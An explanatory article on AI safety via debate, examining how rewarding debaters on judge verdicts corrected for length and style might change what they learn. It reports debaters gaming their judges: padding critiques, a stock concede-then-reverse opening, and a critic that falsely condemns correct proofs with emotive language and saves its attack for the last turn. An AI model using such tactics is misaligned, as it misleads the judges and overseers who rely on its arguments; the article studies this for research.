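# Training AI debaters on verdicts corrected for length and style

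## How debaters are rewarded and what a style correction does

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Human and language model judges both tend to prefer the longer of two equally good arguments, and formatting such as lists and bold text also helps a little. A debater trained on these judges' decisions can therefore gain by padding its arguments. One remedy is to estimate how much length and style sway the judge, subtract that amount, and reward debaters on what remains. Chatbot leaderboards have used this kind of correction since 2024, and it works fairly well there. But leaderboards only measure texts that already exist, while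 a debater in training goes on to write new ones.

### The debate game

In the 2018 game, both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The debate follows one line of dispute until it reaches a point small enough for the judge to settle. Because the judge doesn't have to consider everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali, the judge can, in principle, be much weaker than the debaters.

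All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others. Where it holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and self-play (training a model against copies of itself, as with the strongest Go programs) should move them towards that strategy.

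Irving and colleagues ran one machine experiment, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Two players, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time; with pixels from the debate, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the lies that won in debate clustered on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels. Even so, it is a small example of how strong players find the places where a fixed judge is easiest to fool.

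### From verdict to reward

Human judges are too slow and expensive to decide every game in a long training run, so the 2018 proposal was to train a model to predict their verdicts. More recent experiments often use a language model as the judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a simple version of the procedure, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran at Google DeepMind. Alice, the generator, writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob, the critic, critiques it. A weaker language model with fixed weights reads the problem, the solution and the critique, but not either player's private reasoning, and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sample this vote eight times and average the results. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

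The two rewards always sum to one, so the game is constant-sum. This is strategically the same as a zero-sum game, because adding a constant to everyone's payoff doesn't change anyone's best move. Alice and Bob are the same model under different prompts, and training in either role updates the same weights.

This reward depends only on the raw verdict (the judge's decision, or its probability that one side won, before any correction), not on the correct answer to the problem. Kenton and colleagues had the answers but used them only to measure the effects of training, because the method is meant for tasks where nobody has them. Any regular error in the judge's verdicts is therefore also an error in the reward. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate.

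### Training with a penalty for drift

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many texts, each text receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward texts more probable. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a probability distribution over its possible replies to a prompt.

Reward alone makes a poor objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy which maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on a handful of texts if several tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward. In practice it shows up as repetitive output and a loss of fluency. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a prompt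 $x$ and a text $y$, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $r$ the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over texts that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

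This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective and collect terms. The objective turns into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on the second term, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

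The trained policy is the reference model with every text reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. For any two texts with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, training multiplies their relative odds by $\exp\big((r_1-r_2)/\beta\big)$. When $\beta$ is small, small differences in reward become large differences in behaviour, whether they come from better reasoning or from extra words.

In debate, Alice's reward depends on what Bob writes, and Bob is learning too. The formula therefore gives Alice's best response if Bob's policy stays fixed, but it does not give the end point of self-play. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, so the formula, which is the textbook account of this kind of training, may not match their run in detail.

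### The Bradley–Terry model

Correcting a verdict for style requires a statistical model of how verdicts come about. The standard one for pairwise contests is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor $i$ a strength $s_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing) equal the difference in strengths. Equal strengths give even odds, and a lead of 1.1 gives a win probability of about 0.75.

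The competitors can be whole chatbots, as on a leaderboard, or individual texts. When they are texts, the strength of a text is its reward, and fitting the model to a set of preference judgments yields a reward model, which gives any text a numerical score. Only differences in strength affect the predictions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains what this means for training. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine the rewards only up to a constant that can vary by prompt, which is harmless because $Z(x)$ absorbs it. But the scale of the rewards affects training, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A correction that squeezes the rewards closer together therefore weakens the training signal, even if it leaves every ranking unchanged.

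### Holding style fixed

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. It ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This amounts to a logistic regression in which each vote is an outcome and the predictors record which chatbot appeared on the left and which on the right.

In August 2024 the site's operators added style to the regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four extra predictors: the differences between the two answers in length, in markdown headers, in bold text and in lists. The fitted model is

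$$P(\text{left wins})=\sigma\big(s_{\text{left}}-s_{\text{right}}+\gamma\cdot z\big),$$

where $z$ holds the four style differences and $\gamma$ their coefficients. The regression estimates strengths and style coefficients together. Whatever the style differences can account for goes into $\gamma$, and the strengths that remain are estimates of how the chatbots would compare if their answers looked alike.

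The operators express each difference as a proportion, $(A-B)/(A+B)$, and then rescale it so that they can compare coefficients. They use a proportion because 20 extra tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) are hardly noticeable between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is about 0.02, but obvious between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is 0.33.

| Style features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
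|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length is the dominant style feature. When the regression leaves it out, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, presumably because long answers tend to contain lists, so the list coefficient picks up the effect of length. A style coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the regression.

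Correcting for all four features changed some chatbots' rankings substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The same approach works when the judge is a model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. They fitted a logistic regression with terms for the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate. Before the correction, telling the baseline chatbot to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so the correction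 seems to have removed more noise than useful information about the quality of the answers.

### One verdict, corrected

If a judge's log-odds of favoring an argument rise by 0.004 for every extra word, and two arguments are equal in substance but one is 150 words longer, the longer one has a lead of $0.004\times150=0.6$ in log-odds. It therefore wins about 65% of the time ($\sigma(0.6)\approx0.65$). The correction subtracts the 0.6, which leaves log-odds of zero and an adjusted verdict of 0.50.

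On the raw verdict, padding gets a reward 0.15 higher than matching the opponent's length. With $\beta=0.05$ and the opponent held fixed, the training formula multiplies the odds of the long version over the short one by $\exp(0.15/0.05)\approx20$. If the reference model was equally likely to write either version, the trained policy is about 20 times as likely to write the long one. On the adjusted verdict, both versions get the same reward, so training doesn't favor padding.

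Real verdicts mix style with substance. Suppose Alice takes six votes of eight with an argument that is 150 words longer than Bob's. Her raw log-odds are $\ln(0.75/0.25)\approx1.10$. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.50, for an adjusted reward of about 0.62, and Bob's becomes 0.38. The rewards still sum to one, because the length difference changes sign when the players swap places. (A unanimous vote is awkward. Its log-odds are infinite and no finite subtraction moves them, so a trainer would first have to pull such votes in from the extremes.)

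The example assumes that the two arguments are equal in substance, which a regression cannot check. LMSYS concedes that its analysis is observational, and notes that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. If part of the 0.004 reflects the value of additional explanation, subtracting the full amount also reduces the reward for explanation.

### From measuring to training

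On a leaderboard, the correction adjusts an average over many votes on answers that chatbots have already written. In training, it would adjust each verdict separately, and the corrected verdicts would shape what the debaters write next. Dubois and colleagues suggested trying their correction in reinforcement learning but did not test it, and nobody appears to have published a run that trains debaters on a verdict fully corrected by regression. Predictions about the outcome therefore have to rely on theory, experiments on ordinary language-model training, and debate runs that penalised length alone.

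There are two reasons to expect the change of use to matter. First, a correction fitted to one kind of text may not suit another. Arena's operators found that style had different effects in answers from chatbots that search the web than in ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), they returned the search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model while they studied the difference. Second, the list of features to correct for is open-ended. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the regression, and in May 2026 the operators added two more terms for biases found in a new source of votes.

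A length correction may have to extrapolate beyond its data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem with the AlpacaEval correction. If a chatbot always writes more than the baseline, the data contain no answers of equal length to show how it would do. One model in the paper had come to write an average of 1,883 more characters per answer, so its corrected win rate may have been wrong.

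Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the fixed texts used to estimate and check a correction, from the policy-induced distribution, the texts the policy writes once it trains on the corrected score. For a leaderboard, the two can stay close, at least until developers start to optimise for the ranking. Training is meant to change what the policy writes, so it makes the two diverge. The 0.004 in the example describes how a judge responded to arguments that debaters wrote before training. Once the adjusted verdict is the reward, those debaters learn to write whatever raises it, and the 0.004 may no longer describe the judge's bias on their new arguments.

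## What debaters learn when the raw verdict is the reward

Any claim about a corrected verdict needs a baseline, most obviously a debater trained on the raw verdict. Three sets of published runs provide this baseline: one from Anthropic in 2023, one from New York University in 2024, and one by Wells and colleagues in 2026. The 2023 and 2024 runs used models far weaker than today's.

The researchers noticed that these debaters used stock phrases, quoted more heavily and, in the 2026 runs, harshly attacked correct work. Padding hardly features in any of the three accounts, although one would expect it because judges like long arguments.

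### Anthropic's runs with Claude 2

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes experiments on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. Two copies of Claude 2 read the passage, and each wrote one argument for one of two answers without seeing the other's argument. The team used only opening statements because models in earlier attempts at the company had ignored their opponents. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, saw the question and both arguments but not the passage. A program checked each marked quotation against the passage and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only the verified ones.

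The reward came straight from the judge's internal scores. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the judge's logits on the tokens that name the two answers, the debaters' rewards are

$$r_A=\ell_A-\ell_B,\qquad r_B=\ell_B-\ell_A.$$

The difference between the two logits is the judge's log-odds. The team at first added a score from a preference model (a reward model for a text's general quality), but later found that debaters learned much the same things without it.

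Rewarding debaters in log-odds instead of probabilities changes how much they gain from padding in lopsided debates. In the earlier example, the judge's log-odds rise by 0.004 for every extra word, so 150 extra words add 0.6 to Anthropic's reward however lopsided the debate is. Under a probability reward like the one Kenton and colleagues used, the same words add 0.15 in an even debate but only about 0.02 for a debater who already has a 95% chance of winning.

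In the main runs, the team trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw an argument, stayed at about 67%, so the improvement depended on the arguments. The three versions of the judge were tested on the same pool of debaters, so the gain came from training the judge rather than from better debaters. Radhakrishnan tested whether stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts and found no strong effect.

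The debaters became more persuasive, in that later versions tended to beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought the debater was learning to find the best evidence for its side. The debaters kept quoting roughly the same amount, although nothing limited how much they could quote. The team would have added a penalty if the amount had risen sharply.

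The debater did pick up one stylistic habit in early runs where the judge was fixed. Answering a reader's question, Radhakrishnan recalled that it had learned simple cues that the judge "really liked". When it had to defend the wrong answer, it would first concede that the right one looked correct "at first glance", then claim that a closer look favoured its own. The habit stopped being a problem once the judge was also being trained.

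A likely reason is that this opening signaled which answer was wrong. A judge trained on correct answers will soon learn to treat it as a warning sign. But training the judge this way requires correct answers, which debate is meant to do without. Anthropic's longer-term plan was to train a judge on questions with known answers, then freeze it while debaters trained on new questions. The debaters would then again face a fixed judge, like the one that had rewarded the habit.

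### Self-play and the lone persuader

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) kept the hidden-passage task but froze the judge while the debaters trained. It used QuALITY's harder questions and set the correct answer against the wrong answer that annotators found most tempting. Each debate had two rounds, so the debaters could reply to each other's openings. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They had first learned the format from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.

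The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on the decisions of human judges. Before fine-tuning, the model was overconfident and too agreeable. It agreed with a single persuader 72% of the time, even though the persuader was defending the right answer only half the time.

The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy directly on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other, with no separate reward model. To get the pairs, one debater wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns, and the debate continued down both branches. The score $C$ of a speech is the judge's average confidence in that debater's side over all the endings that include the speech. One debate yields four endings and three pairs, and 1,252 questions argued from both sides gave 7,512 pairs in each of two iterations. For each pair, the probability with which the policy should prefer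 speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ was

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0-C_1)\big),\qquad \gamma=7.$$

(This $\gamma$ is a scale factor and has nothing to do with the style coefficients of the leaderboard regression.)

Suppose 150 words of padding raise the judge's confidence from 0.50 to 0.65. The target preference for the padded speech is then $\sigma(7\times0.15)\approx0.74$. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.5, a policy that fits this target exactly multiplies the odds of the padded speech over the plain one by $\exp(1.05/0.5)\approx8$.

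Arnesen and colleagues also tried the log-odds and the logarithm of the judge's confidence as rewards. Both did better than the standard version of the method, which records only which speech scored higher. But the models trained on them won only 42% and 41% of debates, respectively, against the model trained on the judge's confidence itself.

Training made the debaters better at winning. Their win rate against the average of all the training checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the final debater beat the initial one 82.5% of the time. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate on the final debaters' transcripts than on the initial ones', although it had never trained on speeches by either.

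The main comparison was with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Consultants also became more persuasive, with the judge's rate of accepting their side rising from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies, averaged over the training checkpoints.

Much of that gap has nothing to do with debating. The judge was right 75% of the time when it saw speeches from two consultants side by side, one arguing for each answer. Rebuttal didn't seem to help, since the judge did just as well on one-round debates, where debaters can't reply.

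In the one-round runs, each side gives one speech, so a debate looks the same to the judge as a pair of consultancies, and any difference in accuracy must come from how the speakers were trained. The judge was more accurate with every version of the debater from halfway through training onward than with any version of the consultant, though the gap to the final consultant was not statistically significant. Training against an opponent apparently taught the models to write more useful speeches.

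The final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the initial model's. The final consultant's contained 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then had a second judge, GPT-4o with no special training, score the same models. The two judges' win rates correlated at 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The researchers take this as a sign that the consultants had partly learned quirks of the judge they trained against, while the debaters had learned something more general.

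"More general" could still include style. Testing with a second judge rules out tricks that work on only one model, but not biases that language models share, such as a preference for length. Debaters that had only learned to write more would probably have transferred well to the second judge too.

Judge accuracy can also fail to reveal a length bias. Arnesen and colleagues measured accuracy in self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself. If both copies add 150 words, the bias cancels out of the verdict, even though either copy would do worse if it alone stopped adding them. A judge can therefore stay accurate while training makes every speech longer. Win rates against earlier checkpoints do include the effect of style, so the 82.5% reflects an unknown mixture of better evidence and better presentation. The 4-point gain in accuracy is the stronger sign that the content improved.

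### A critic that attacked everything

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, gave the two debaters different roles. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, a critic responded, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. In a longer version, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then made a closing statement. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, played both debaters. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B in another. The debates involved no hidden passage or verified quotations, so the judge had to follow the mathematics as best it could. Each piece of writing, including private reasoning, was limited to 768 tokens.

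The judge's decision set zero-sum rewards for the two players. For each problem the models played eight debates, and the algorithm compared each player's reward with the average for the same role:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}r_j.$$

It then made the texts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less so.

Wells and colleagues ran two comparisons without a critic. In one, the proposer faced the judge alone, which they expected to give the worst results. In the other, the reward was based on whether the answer was correct, which they expected to give the best. The share of correct proposals on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, the debate runs scored between the two comparisons, as hoped. With the strong judge, which could distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start, the runs were hard to tell apart. Debate's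 advantage over a lone proposer is tentative, because the results come from a single random seed and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone proposer's.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates with Llama as judge, Llama's decisions were correct much less often after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and by a smaller amount.

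The transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to use strong, emotive language to condemn whatever it was given as incomplete or not a proper proof. In the longer debates, it had also learned to call the proposal correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. This happened even though the debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth.

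Proposals kept improving even under a judge that rejected good ones. Wells and colleagues observe that the proposer still does best by offering the strongest solution it can, and the formula above shows how that can work. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct proposals and 60% of wrong ones, and that a harsher critic cuts these figures to 40% and 10%. Every proposer's average reward falls, but a correct proposal still earns 0.30 more than a wrong one. Because the formula subtracts the average, the overall drop cancels out and the push towards correct answers stays the same. The push disappears only as the judge approaches rejecting everything, because correct and wrong proposals then earn almost the same reward.

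A bias that affects good and bad proposals equally can therefore ruin the judge's accuracy while doing the proposer little harm. Wells and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable to a developer who keeps only the proposals. The bias is still a problem for anyone who wants to read the critiques or use the judge's verdicts for anything besides training.

They blame two features of the game. One is that the critic earns its reward by persuading the judge that the proposal is wrong, whether or not it is, and gets nothing for being honest. A critic that admits a correct solution is correct loses the point, while one that invents a flaw might win it. In the 2018 version of debate, both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a wrong one. The Anthropic and New York runs had also removed that option by assigning one debater the wrong answer.

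The other feature is that the critic speaks last. The delayed attack fits this explanation well, since the critic makes its strongest accusation when the proposer can no longer reply. Possible repairs include penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded, and having both sides write their closing statements simultaneously. Wells and colleagues are unsure whether such repairs would produce a sound game or just expose subtler failures one after another.

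Their runs did not vary either feature, so the diagnosis rests on the rules of the game and a reading of the transcripts. The two features also can't be the full explanation. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' basic game had both, yet with a word limit on critiques, their debate training reduced reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues attribute the conflicting results partly to the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used.

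### Debate without a judge to persuade

In prover–estimator debate, the reward no longer depends on persuading a judge. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover picks the one it thinks the estimator has misjudged most, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim simple enough for a trusted checker, the oracle, to decide. For each claim, the estimator loses $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability it gave and $y$ is the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The prover's reward depends on the oracle's findings. Good writing can increase the reward only if it misleads the estimator or the oracle.

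Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models this way on QuALITY, with larger commercial models as the oracle. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, its average reward was mostly negative, and its smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the training curves look more like those of a prover that learned almost nothing. Whether this design would keep debaters from drifting in style is still unknown, because the prover's policy barely changed.

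### Length, tone and content

A length correction depends only on word count. The table applies the illustrative rate of 0.004 log-odds per word to the changes that appeared in training and to the runaway critiques from Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs.

| Change in the arguments | Reported by | Kind of change | Effect of a length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques grow when nothing limits them | Kenton and colleagues | Length | Removes the gain, if the rate is right |
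| Stock opening that concedes, then reverses | Radhakrishnan | Phrasing | Takes back about 0.09 for some 23 words |
| 96% more quoted words | Arnesen and colleagues | Content, possibly also length | Charges for the evidence if the speech gets longer |
| Emotive condemnation | Wells and colleagues | Tone | None at equal length |
| Objections with no basis | Wells and colleagues | Content | None at equal length |
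| Attack held back until the last turn | Wells and colleagues | Timing | None at equal length |

Correcting for length could do damage when debaters quote more. If a speech quotes 118 words instead of 60 and is otherwise unchanged, the correction lowers its log-odds by 0.23. Yet the quotations are the only part of the speech that the judge has been told to trust, and its only view of the passage. Arnesen and colleagues counted quoted words, which doesn't show whether the speeches got longer or the quotations replaced other text. If they replaced other text, a length correction would not penalize them. To avoid penalizing useful quotations, a trainer could leave verified quotations out of the word count, but debaters would then have a reason to quote passages that add nothing.

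Tone would need its own term in the regression, like the one LMArena added to its leaderboard. That term would correct for the 2026 critics' emotive language, but a critic could still complain politely that a solution isn't a complete proof. This complaint is often true but usually irrelevant, because these problems ask for an answer, not a proof. A regression on surface features cannot distinguish it from a fair objection that the solution skips a necessary step. Distinguishing the two requires checking the mathematics, which the judge was failing to do.

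The 2026 game raises a practical difficulty too. When two debaters write the same kind of speech, as in the Anthropic and New York runs, the difference in their lengths is a natural thing to correct for. A solution and a critique are different kinds of text, and there is no reason why they should be equally long. It makes more sense to compare critiques with other critiques of work on the same problem, and the averaging step already does this. If the trainer subtracts $\lambda L_i$ from each critic's reward, where $L_i$ is the length of the critique and $\lambda$ the charge per word, the quantity that drives learning becomes

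$$A_i-\lambda\,(L_i-\bar L),$$

with $\bar L$ the average length in the group of eight. A critique then pays only for the words it uses beyond its rivals. Eight equally long and equally abusive critiques would pay nothing.

The 768-token limit in the Wells runs was a crude control on length. It allowed well over 500 words of English, so critiques may still have grown longer within it. The critics in those runs learned to sway the judge with harsh language, while those of Kenton and colleagues, in preliminary runs with no word limit, learned to do so with longer critiques. The two teams used different models, judges and problems, so this difference is not evidence that limiting length led the critics to use harsh language instead. Testing that would take two runs that differ only in the limit.

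## What theory predicts when the adjusted verdict is the target

A length correction might push debaters towards harsher language, or it might reduce both padding and harshness. The outcome depends partly on how the debaters wrote before training, which the data used to fit the correction may not show at all. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point for one policy that writes single answers, with no opponent. Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for debate, so the debate calculations below extend theirs, using invented numbers.

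### Reliance and the correction that removes it

The framework starts from a list of measurable features of a text, $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, such as its length or its tone. The linear reliance of a score on these features is the set of coefficients that a least-squares regression of the score on all of them returns. If $\Phi$ is the column of features, $\tilde R$ the score and $\mu$ the collection of texts, then

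$$g(\tilde R;\mu)=\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi\tilde R].$$

The inverted matrix handles features that tend to occur together. If long texts usually contain lists, it works out what each contributes when the other stays the same. To correct for feature $i$, a trainer subtracts its share:

$$M_i(\tilde R)=\tilde R-g_i\,\phi_i.$$

Rerunning the regression on the same texts now gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature $i$ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. This result is guaranteed by construction, so checking a correction on the data that produced it is not much of a test.

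The coefficient is zero on those texts but may not be on others. If the score is an exact weighted sum of the listed features, however, the regression recovers the same weights from any texts, so a coefficient of zero stays zero after training. Reliance can return only if the score includes something that a weighted sum of those features can't capture, such as a curved relationship, an interaction between two features, or a feature missing from the list. Real judges' scores presumably include all three.

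A linear correction can fail when the effect of length levels off. Suppose a judge's log-odds rise by 0.004 per word up to 300 words and not at all after that. A correction fitted to arguments under 300 words removes the effect of length exactly. If debaters later write 400 or 500 words, the correction still subtracts 0.004 for each word past 300, even though those words no longer raise the judge's log-odds, so the adjusted verdict favours the shorter argument.

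Lamparth and colleagues simulated a score with a squared term. When they changed only the average value of the targeted feature in the audit data, its coefficient went from 1.0 to −1.4. The same recipe therefore subtracted the feature in the first case, which made the trained policy worse by the true measure of quality, and added it in the second, which made the policy better.

They also found a gap of this kind in real reward models. One published correction fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. When they pooled answers to many prompts, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. They then used each corrected model to pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt (best-of-N selection, a stand-in for training that takes less compute). Among answers to the same prompt, the average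 strength of the correlation had risen slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and in three models its sign had flipped, so that shorter answers now tended to score higher. The win rate of the chosen answers fell for two models and rose for two, by less than two percentage points each time.

Those effects are small. A different published correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity, did better. It weakened the correlation among same-prompt answers in all five models and improved the win rate in four, though the win rate fell by almost four points in the fifth.

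Part of the problem with the curve was that it pooled answers to different prompts. Answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt, so a length effect that comes from differences between prompts doesn't affect selection. A regression on the difference in length between two opposing arguments mostly avoids this problem, because both arguments address the same question.

### A missing feature

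*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) observes that existing corrections generally tackle a single bias, which researchers have to identify first. Suppose a trainer has identified length but not emphasis. The judge's log-odds rise by 0.002 for every extra word and by 0.5 for every unit of emphasis, where a unit might be a few phrases like "fatal error". In the audit data, emphasis rises by one unit for every 250 words. A regression on length alone attributes both effects to length:

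$$0.002+\frac{0.5}{250}=0.004.$$

That is the coefficient from the earlier padding example, except that half of it now comes from emphasis.

Now a 150-word argument with one unit of emphasis meets a plain 300-word argument of equal substance. A fair verdict would be 0.50.

| Correction | Log-odds for the short, emphatic argument | Its win probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $-0.3+0.5=0.2$ | 0.55 |
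| True length effect, 0.002 per word | $0.2+0.3=0.5$ | 0.62 |
| Fitted length effect, 0.004 per word | $0.2+0.6=0.8$ | 0.69 |
| True effects of length and emphasis | $0.5-0.5=0$ | 0.50 |

The judge's two biases partly cancel in the raw verdict. The emphatic argument gains 0.5 for its tone and loses 0.3 for being short. Correcting for length removes the 0.3 loss, so the verdict moves further from 0.50 even when the trainer has measured the effect of length exactly. The fitted correction removes the loss and also adds a 0.3 bonus for brevity. A plain 150-word argument would get this bonus too, and would beat the plain 300-word one 57% of the time.

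The example also shows how reliance comes back. Let $L$ be the difference in length and $E$ the difference in emphasis. After the fitted correction, the adjusted log-odds are

$$0.002L+0.5E-0.004L=0.5E-0.002L.$$

On the audit data, $E$ averages $L/250$, so the two terms cancel and a regression shows no effect of length. If debaters learn to be equally emphatic at every length, the terms no longer cancel, and the adjusted verdict falls by 0.002 for every extra word.

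Including emphasis in the regression would solve this problem, as long as the audit data contain some long plain arguments and some short emphatic ones. If emphasis always increased with length, no regression could separate their effects.

### Whether emphasis rises or falls

Whether debaters trained on the corrected verdict will become more emphatic depends on what they would have written anyway.

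Suppose the untrained debater writes only two kinds of argument, equally often. The opponent always writes the plain 300-word argument, the reward is a probability, and $\beta=0.05$, as in the padding example. The training formula then gives the share of emphatic arguments after training.

| What the untrained debater writes | Emphatic share, raw verdict | Emphatic share, fitted correction |
|---|---|---|
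| Short emphatic or long plain arguments | 73% | 98% |
| Short plain or long emphatic arguments | 98% | 72% |

The judge, the audit data and the correction are the same in both rows. In the first row, the correction removes plain arguments' only advantage, their length. In the second, emphatic arguments were also longer, so penalizing length makes them less attractive.

In this example's audit data, longer arguments are more emphatic, as in the second row. A debater whose arguments follow this pattern would therefore become less emphatic under the correction than under the raw verdict. The first row is more plausible when a debater has to choose between length and emphasis. For example, a debater with a tight word limit may call a step "obviously wrong" because that takes fewer words than explaining why.

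Some undesirable features are associated with short texts. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors had behaved badly, according to other users. Controlling for the model and the post, they found that answers endorsing the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. This is only an association, and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts had no reliable link to length. But if a policy's flattering answers are its short ones, a length penalty will lower their scores less than those of its other answers.

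Correcting for length may also make debaters overconfident. Models can write more when they are unsure, because they hedge, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. A length penalty therefore adds to an existing bias against hedging. Lamparth and colleagues report one training experiment, with twelve runs, in which a length penalty left the model overconfident but did not measurably change its sycophancy.

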